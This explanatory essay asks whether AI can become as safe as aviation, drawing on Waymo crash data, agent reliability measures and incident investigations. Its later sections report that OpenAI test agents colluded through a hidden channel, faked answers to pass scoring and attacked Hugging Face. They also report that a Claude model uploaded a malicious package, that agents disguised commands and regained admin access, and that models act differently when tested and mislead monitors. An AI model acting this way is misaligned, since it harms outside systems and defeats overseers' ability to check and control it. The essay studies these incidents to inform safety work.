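### Three cars in one construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction area on US 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from freeways on 11 November because its cars kept entering construction zones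 despite earlier corrections. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction closure.

The ban covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas, from the San Francisco Bay Area to Miami. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that this halt to freeway rides was California's second that year.

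Cars that run the same program are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, a common-mode failure across the fleet, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed a similar case in Phoenix, where two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck a few minutes apart. Carscoops reported in November 2026 that Waymo had issued two recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In the most dramatic case, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, China, in April 2026, including on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted.

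Shared faults also make a long record less reassuring. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by a series of different software versions. The fleet drove about 100 million of them in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. At that mileage and Waymo's average crash rate, a crash with a serious injury or death happens about once every five months. An update that made such crashes five times as common would cause about one in its first month, which could easily be mistaken for bad luck. Crashes with minor injuries are frequent enough to reveal a problem sooner, but only if the new fault causes those too.

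### What the mileage shows about deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so the 3/λ rule for failure-free tests gives about 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman used a similar figure of 300 million miles and estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years to cover it at its then-current pace of 50,000 rides a week. The fleet has since grown so quickly that at its early 2026 pace it would have passed 275 million miles in July.

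Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless car, in San Francisco in January 2025. An SUV travelling at high speed hit a line of vehicles, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park. The rider was thrown in front of another car and died in hospital. In August 2026, after the period in Waymo's analysis, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

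In the published accounts, none of these deaths looks like the result of a Waymo driving mistake. But the human rate of 1.09 includes people who died through somebody else's fault, so a fair test has to count deaths the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. If only deaths caused by the driver counted, and these were half the total, the required distance would double to 550 million miles. If every death counts, two deaths raise the required distance to about 580 million miles.

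In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, they would have had about six in 271 million miles, compared with at least two for Waymo. Drivers with that rate would have two or fewer over the same distance about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The comparison may also favor Waymo because it did more of its driving on slow streets. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to establish a difference in deaths.

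The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A car that avoids nearly all serious injuries is probably also better than human drivers at avoiding deaths, but a rare fault on fast roads could kill people without first causing many lesser injuries.

### Road and air on one scale

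Road safety statistics are given per mile, airline statistics per flight, and aviation's design limits per hour. To convert them all to hours, the next table assumes an average speed of 30 miles per hour for American traffic as a whole and 15 for a robotaxi in a city, and an average flight of 2.5 hours. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American road death rate, which was about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022.

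| Event | Rate per hour | Multiple of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo crash with any injury | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| Death on American roads | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 400 |
| Waymo crash with serious injury or death | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 170 |
| Fatal airline accident, 2021-2025 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 70 |
| Limit for one catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

Waymo's rate of serious crashes is close to the airlines' rate of fatal accidents, partly because measuring by the hour favours slow vehicles. Assuming airliners average 450 miles per hour, they have about one fatal accident per 6 billion miles, while Waymo has had one serious crash per 90 million. The Waymo figure is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. A fatal airline accident can also kill hundreds of people.

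The last row gives the limit for a single failure condition, while the accident rates include every cause.

A crash to which the car's own behaviour contributed would be a closer equivalent of a system failure. Of the serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, about eight might qualify, counting the doubtful ones, over at least 100 million miles. Most of these caused minor injuries. At 15 miles per hour, that is about 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour. Aviation's limit for a major failure condition, which can include injuries, is 10⁻⁵ per hour. By this very rough measure, the best robotaxis perform about as well as aviation requires at Level C, the highest level at which regulators are currently considering learned components, but their record is far from demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

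Waymo does better than human drivers on injuries, but that doesn't prove that AI can be as safe as flying, which is a different standard. "Better than a human driver" compares the total harm from two ways of driving, a sensible test when the alternative is an ordinary driver. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating that average doesn't make a deployment "safe", and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls it "an unlivable standard".

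Being as reliable as an aircraft system means meeting an absolute limit for each dangerous failure, which the manufacturer has to address before anyone flies. A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still miss that limit. Cutting injury crashes by 82% leaves about a sixth as many, but getting from the American road death rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour would take a 400-fold reduction. A robotaxi company could also have an excellent average while a single known fault sends its cars into construction zones, and aviation's rules would require a fix for that fault however good the average was.

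### Learned controllers in the air

The record in aviation is much smaller by comparison. The best-known learned flight controllers are those that flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights. DARPA, the American military's research agency, reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the controller during the dogfights. Even if all 21 flights had gone without an intervention, they would only support the claim that fewer than about one flight in seven needs one. The developers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during this period, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

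Airbus has flown a system much closer to the runway camera. In its ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, an A350 used image recognition to take off and land automatically. About 450 of the project's 500 or so flights collected video for developing the system. It was tested on six flights, each with five take-offs and landings. Thirty successful landings would only support a failure rate below about 10%, but the limit for a catastrophic failure on landing is a few in a billion.

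Crashes of small drones do little harm, so their developers publish failures more freely. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes races between a learned controller called Swift and three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, but it lost eight races by colliding with a gate or its opponent. A controller can evidently beat champion pilots and still crash in about a third of its races, because racing rewards speed more than it punishes crashes.

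Unlike a learned controller, Garmin's emergency landing system, Autoland, is conventional software. If the pilot of a small aircraft collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system chooses an airport, makes radio announcements, lands and stops the engine. It finds the runway using satellite navigation and a stored database, so it doesn't have to recognise one in an image. The FAA first approved it in 2020. Its first complete use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when it landed a King Air near Denver after the aircraft lost cabin pressure.

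Autoland had never been used in a real emergency when it entered service. Regulators approved it on the basis of requirements, analysis and tests, and because it normally takes over only when nobody on board is able to fly the aircraft. Waymo has a huge service record but no way to trace its networks' behaviour to requirements. A certifier can extend the case for Autoland to a similar aircraft by checking what has changed, but Waymo's record on city streets was little help in predicting what would happen at a freeway construction site.

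### Agents built on language models

Many people now judge AI's reliability by agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by time horizon. An agent's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In August 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but the gap between GPT-5's two horizons shows how much shorter tasks must be for a modest gain in reliability.

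METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99.9% success gives a task length of about two seconds. That figure is too rough to take literally, partly because a few faulty test questions would keep any model below 99.9%. But it does show that a long time horizon at 80% success is very weak evidence of reliability at the levels aviation requires.

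If an agent's failures come at a constant rate, an 80% horizon of H hours means about 0.22/H failures per hour of human work.

| 80% time horizon | Failures per hour of work | Multiple of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.22 | 220 million |
| 10 hours | 0.022 | 22 million |
| 1,000 hours | 0.00022 | 220,000 |

To reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an agent would need an 80% horizon of about 220 million hours, or more than 100,000 years of full-time work. This comparison is harsh on agents because most of their failures are harmless, as when code doesn't run and somebody tries again. But even if only one failure in 10,000 did catastrophic harm, an agent with a 10-hour horizon would cause such harm at about 2,000 times the allowed rate.

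Consistency is a separate problem. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts. If it always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, users can learn not to give it those tasks. If it fails at random, it will complete a given task eight times in a row only 43% of the time, and a successful trial run is weak evidence about the next run. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) measured consistency on customer service tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

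Models have become much more capable since then, but their reliability may be improving more slowly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), tested whether 14 models give consistent results, cope with small changes to a task, predict their own errors and avoid serious harm when they fail. They found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Developers mostly compete on average scores, and an agent can raise its average by solving harder tasks without becoming more consistent on easy ones.

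## Will AI become safe in the way flying did?

The best-known argument that it will comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In 2023, according to TechSpot, LeCun compared questions about AI safety to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet in 1930, and nobody had built human-level AI in 2023. (Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, but the first jet aircraft didn't fly until 1939.) In an interview published as TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that "it took decades for airliners to become super safe" and credited fine tuning and careful engineering. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

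1. In 1930 nobody could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets didn't exist.
2. Turbojets became extremely safe anyway, because engineers kept testing and improving them.
3. Human-level AI is now where the turbojet was in 1930.
4. Engineers will be able to improve AI in the same way.
5. Therefore AI will become safe too.

The comparison with 1930 is a good reply to the argument that AI must be dangerous because nobody has a complete plan for making it safe, since early jet engineers had no such plan either. But predicting that AI will become safe also requires premise 4, which depends on whether AI has the conditions that let aviation improve.

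LeCun hasn't changed his mind. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told a meeting in Seoul in October that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity can't appear suddenly. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that human-level AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. Even if he is right, the comparison with 1930 fits less well now, because AI systems that he considers far from human-level have already broken into real companies' computers, whereas no turbojet could hurt anyone then.

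LeCun doesn't expect refinement alone to make AI safe. He told TIME that designers could hard-wire objectives so that a system can't produce an output that violates them. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he also says that a safe system must predict the consequences of its actions, which he thinks language models can't do reliably. The design resembles an aircraft's run-time monitor, but that monitor can be conventional software, while LeCun's predictor is a neural network. If the network wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the hard-wired objectives won't block it.

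### What made flying safer

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months, killing 56 people. Airlines stopped flying the type, and the Royal Navy recovered wreckage from the seabed. Engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until it cracked. They blamed metal fatigue, and a public inquiry made the findings available to everyone who built airliners.

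Several conditions made this kind of learning possible.

| Condition | Example from aviation |
|---|---|
| Accidents that society survives and can examine | The Comet crashes left wreckage, and other Comets to test |
| Public investigations | Government agencies publish their findings, with the aim of preventing accidents instead of assigning blame |
| Confidential incident reports | NASA has collected reports from US crews and others since 1976 and removes the names; the FAA usually waives penalties for honest mistakes reported promptly |
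| Shared data | A defect that one airline finds leads to a correction for every operator of the type |
| Groundings | US regulators kept the Boeing 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months |
| Slow change of designs | The A320 entered service in 1988, and airlines still buy versions of it |
| Trained pilots as a backup | The crew recovered Qantas flight 72 after its computers pushed the nose down |

These conditions reinforce each other. A two-year investigation is worthwhile because the same design will still be flying when it ends. Pilots keep many failures from becoming crashes, and reports of these incidents let engineers correct some faults before anyone dies.

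The trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers, according to a note TIME's editors added to LeCun's interview. Hundreds of people still died in airline accidents in 2025, more than seventy years after the first jet service. If AI follows the same course, it will harm people along the way, including some who never agreed to take the risk.

### Six days at OpenAI

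AI's closest equivalent to an air accident investigation followed a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software through one specified vulnerability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages through a service for installing software, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

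Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified vulnerability couldn't be used to break in. Within hours, the group worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it. But the agents' reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

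Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. This was much faster than an air accident report, which often takes a year or more, but the terms of the investigation were also much narrower.

| | Typical air accident investigation | METR's inquiry |
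|---|---|---|
| Scope | The investigators decide | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Evidence | Wreckage, recorders and usually identical aircraft | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but no access to the main model |
| Origin of the fault | Investigators can follow it back to design or manufacture | How training produced the behaviour was out of scope |
| Published text | The agency has the final word | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

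OpenAI cooperated within these terms. It invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, and METR reports no important redactions beyond those it describes. But METR also acknowledges that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with legal powers doesn't have to weigh this, because it can investigate without being invited.

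The evidence was harder to trust than a flight recorder, which can be damaged in a crash but isn't edited by the aircraft. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the team had to leave much of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had misled the team. About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands that agents had disguised, although METR found only small tests of the technique.

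### Can investigators find the cause?

METR's terms excluded training, so the only account of the behaviour's origin is OpenAI's own technical report. The report attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely give up, and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

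OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It used a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one training run. These rewards plausibly explain the July attack, which gives engineers something to change, but the link is still an inference, and METR's terms did not include checking it. To test it properly, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the faulty rewards and see whether the behaviour still appeared.

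LeCun has a simpler explanation. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI's sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He is right that a better sandbox would have prevented the attack. But METR found that the instructions clearly limited the agents to the specified vulnerability, and that agents joined the attack after recognising it was out of scope. It would be more accurate to say that they did what training had rewarded. A better sandbox would contain that problem without removing it.

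Investigators of AI accidents have one great advantage over those in aviation, because they can run the accident again. Anthropic did this for incidents in which its Claude models got into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

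Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence the model saw, whereas a crash investigator cannot restart a flight and change an instrument reading. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

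A harmful action is weak evidence about its cause until someone studies it closely. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a model may do something harmful for innocent reasons, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up innocent explanations. But in the Mythos 5 case, closer study made the innocent explanation less likely.

Even with full access to its own models and data, Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training for its models' biased reasoning. Examples appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on. By contrast, engineers studying the Comet airliner could identify cracks in the metal and calculate how many flights had produced them.

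### Does retraining remove the fault?

Retraining has reduced the fault but not removed it. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. No aviation regulator would return an aircraft to service if the original fault still appeared in three out of ten tests after a repair.

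That comparison is a little unfair, because the test combined an instruction to hack with a task that had no permitted solution, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's customers get. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how far the result applies to real systems. But whatever the percentage, engineers can't approve a repair if they can't tell whether it works outside the test. Retraining can also have side effects.

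Some of the most effective corrections leave the model unchanged. In early experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could cut a model's rate of attacks on outside systems more than 100-fold. It also says that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack. These measures are quick and easy to apply, but they work only where somebody has installed them, and OpenAI had not used them in the July test.

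### Reports, rivals and groundings

Accidents are too rare and too harmful to be aviation's only source of lessons. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry also collect detailed data on near-misses, which investigators use to review individual cases and find patterns. AI has many near-misses to collect. In one case, security testers hid instructions in an email and got Microsoft's Copilot agent to reveal private information without the user noticing.

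AI companies could collect such cases more thoroughly than airlines do, because they can record everything their agents do and don't have to wait for people to report them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

A company still has to look in the right place. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a group that included an incident from January, which it didn't discover until August or later. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents might have been responsible. The first signs had come earlier, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A confidential, industry-wide reporting scheme might have alerted OpenAI to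 similar signs elsewhere.

The law gives AI companies less reason to be open than it gives airlines. US law keeps the aviation accident board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a manufacturer can help establish the cause of an accident with somewhat less fear of being held liable for what it reveals. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the attack. A state can reasonably investigate a company whose product attacked another business, but if disclosure mainly leads to subpoenas, lawyers will advise companies to disclose less.

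Competition is probably a harder obstacle to overcome. Airbus loses little if Boeing learns why an Airbus computer failed. For AI companies, the details that explain why a model behaves badly may also explain how to build a better one. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies can share some of what went wrong, as Anthropic did when it published the full Mythos 5 transcript, but sharing how they trained the model would hurt their competitive position much more.

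An AI model is easier to ground than an aircraft, at least when it runs only on the developer's computers. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack by 23 July, three days after connecting it to Hugging Face. On 29 July it found one more version still running. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the company also paused reinforcement learning for new models for two weeks. By comparison, Airbus took 29 days to issue its alert about the faulty A320 software.

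But OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. An aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of a type, even if the owners object. Nobody has that kind of control over a model once people have downloaded its weights.

Stopping one model may also leave behind work that another model can use, whereas grounding an aircraft doesn't pass its faults to the next type. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found decryption material and code that the earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

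### New models every few months

A lesson from an accident is most useful if it still applies when the investigation ends. Approval of the PilotEye camera system has apparently taken five years so far. In much less time, Anthropic went from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which caused the January incident, to Opus 4.7 and then Opus 5. METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

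Speed has benefits, because a correction can reach every user overnight and a widely used model accumulates operating hours far faster than an aircraft. A million copies running nonstop without a serious failure would take only about four months to reach the 3 billion hours needed to support a claim that the model meets the limit for catastrophic failures.

Those hours would be weaker evidence than they seem. The developer might well replace the model at the end of the four months, and the count would start again. The hours would also reflect only what people happened to ask in those months, and agents like the ones in July may behave very differently when they have impossible tasks and can contact each other. METR says that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. That pattern ended in an attack two months later, which in aviation would be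 a short time to notice a pattern, find its cause and correct it.

LeCun opposes calls to slow AI down, which is in tension with his own example, since jets took decades to become safe. He could reply that human-level AI is far enough away to leave time for refinement at the current speed. That would be consistent, but his argument would then depend on a forecast about AI progress as well as on the history of jets. Anthropic has drawn the opposite conclusion from its incidents and supports coordinated limits on the pace of development, so that safety research can keep up.

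### Who takes over when an agent goes wrong?

Pilots are in the cockpit, share the danger, know what the aircraft should be doing and can often take control within seconds. Most AI agents have no such supervisor. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody watched them the way a pilot watches an autopilot.

OpenAI is building something closer to an air traffic control room. Automatic monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. The company aims to notify people within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though engineers find it much easier to build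 a monitor for an attack they have already seen.

An hour is quick enough for an attack that develops over days but too slow for an agent that deletes a database in a second, so the monitor has to block that kind of action by itself. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. The ones that block actions as they happen did well, but a newer kind that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too, much as a faulty sensor on an aircraft can mislead a backup system that relies on it.

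### Failures that nobody could learn from

The most serious objection to the turbojet argument is that people can only refine a technology if society survives its failures. The Comet crashes were terrible for those involved, but the rest of society carried on and built better aircraft. If a future AI system helped someone start a deadly pandemic, or disabled essential services and resisted attempts to stop it, society might not recover enough to build a safer version.

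LeCun told TIME that this fear is like imagining that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet and send a thousand people across the ocean in it without testing it. No sensible company would skip testing, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Unlike a new engine on a test stand, which can injure the people nearby, a capable agent with internet access can reach outsiders who don't know that a test is under way. OpenAI is responding with several independent layers of isolation, which should help. The company also warns that models may discover new vulnerabilities and attack the controls themselves, so containment has to improve as fast as the models do.

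Every AI failure so far has been survivable, and companies have learned from several of them. Both facts are important to the case that AI will follow aviation, but the record is short. By the rule engineers use for failure-free tests, four years without a catastrophe support only the claim that catastrophes average fewer than about three every four years. Even that assumes next year's systems will be no more dangerous than last year's.

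### When the test changes the behaviour

A language model may behave differently when it is tested, because any signs of the test are part of its input, whereas an engine runs the same way whether or not anybody is measuring it. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated. A good test result could mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when it appears to be observed. A bad result could also be misleading if the model would have been more careful with real systems.

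The evidence does not show that models have a settled plan to deceive people. METR found that when agents reasoned about falsifying their transcripts, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Investigators can also look directly for differences between how a model behaves in tests and in use, as Anthropic did by editing transcripts and examining the network's internal activity. These methods are promising, but Anthropic still describes building tests that reflect a model's behavior in use as an open research problem. Engineers testing a conventional aircraft part can usually assume it will behave in use as it did in testing under the same conditions, and concentrate on choosing those conditions.

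### Bounded and unbounded uses

A certifier can ask whether a runway camera works within 6,000 metres of a runway in good weather, but nobody can list the conditions a chatbot or general-purpose agent will face, because people can ask it anything. LeCun himself says, in criticising language models, that developers can train a model on common questions but there will always be many rarer ones on which it may produce nonsense.

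He would presumably reply that many valuable uses of AI are narrow. In *Learning Abstractions*, he says that automatic emergency braking based on neural networks has reduced frontal collisions by 40%. The 2015 study he cites measured the effect of low-speed braking systems on rear-end crashes. LeCun dates the wide use of neural networks for recognising images to 2013, so most of the cars in that study probably didn't use them for braking. His general point still holds, because a braking system has one job and a few ways to fail, and engineers can count its failures, much as they now can for Waymo's cars.

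Developers can also narrow a general model by limiting which tools it can use and what it can access. A model that sorts invoices without an internet connection is very different from the agents in the July attack, even if the weights are identical. The turbojet argument is fairly convincing for such uses, because people can define the task, survive the mistakes and keep the design unchanged for long enough to learn from it. It is least convincing for general agents that act for hours with access to other people's systems. Companies are also improving these agents fastest.

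### Should AI copy aviation's institutions?

METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, it thinks investigators should establish what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations. The case for this is strong and doesn't depend on anyone fully understanding neural networks. Aviation had investigators long before it had flight recorders, and Anthropic overturned its first explanation of Mythos 5 within months by taking a second look.

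To match an air accident board, such a body would need the legal right to preserve and run the model involved. OpenAI locked away the main model from the July attack, which was sensible for security but meant METR could not query the model or repeat the incident. The body would also need access to training records, control over the text of its reports, and some protection for companies and employees who report problems early. None of this would require a company to publish its weights, since air accident investigators already handle manufacturers' confidential designs.

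Sceptics think that copying aviation would make AI look safe without making it safe. Aviation investigators can recommend a specific repair because engineers know how the parts work, and regulators can check that every aircraft has received it. An AI investigator may be able to recommend only more training of a certain kind, followed by tests that the model might distinguish from ordinary use. By the time a careful report came out, the company might have withdrawn the model. A certificate based on such a process could reassure the public more than it should.

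Some critics of current practice would rather copy the nuclear industry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. The comparison suits people who worry about failures that nobody could learn from, because nuclear operators can't rely on meltdowns to teach them how to improve. But nuclear engineers know which physical states they have to avoid and can build a simple system that shuts the reactor down, while nobody has a comparable list of states to avoid for a general-purpose agent.

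Certification will be hard to transfer, as sceptics say, but investigations are still worth doing because they would show engineers what a certificate ought to cover. The terms of investigations are already improving. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for eight weeks instead of six days and can be extended. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic signed it voluntarily, so a company with more to hide could refuse.
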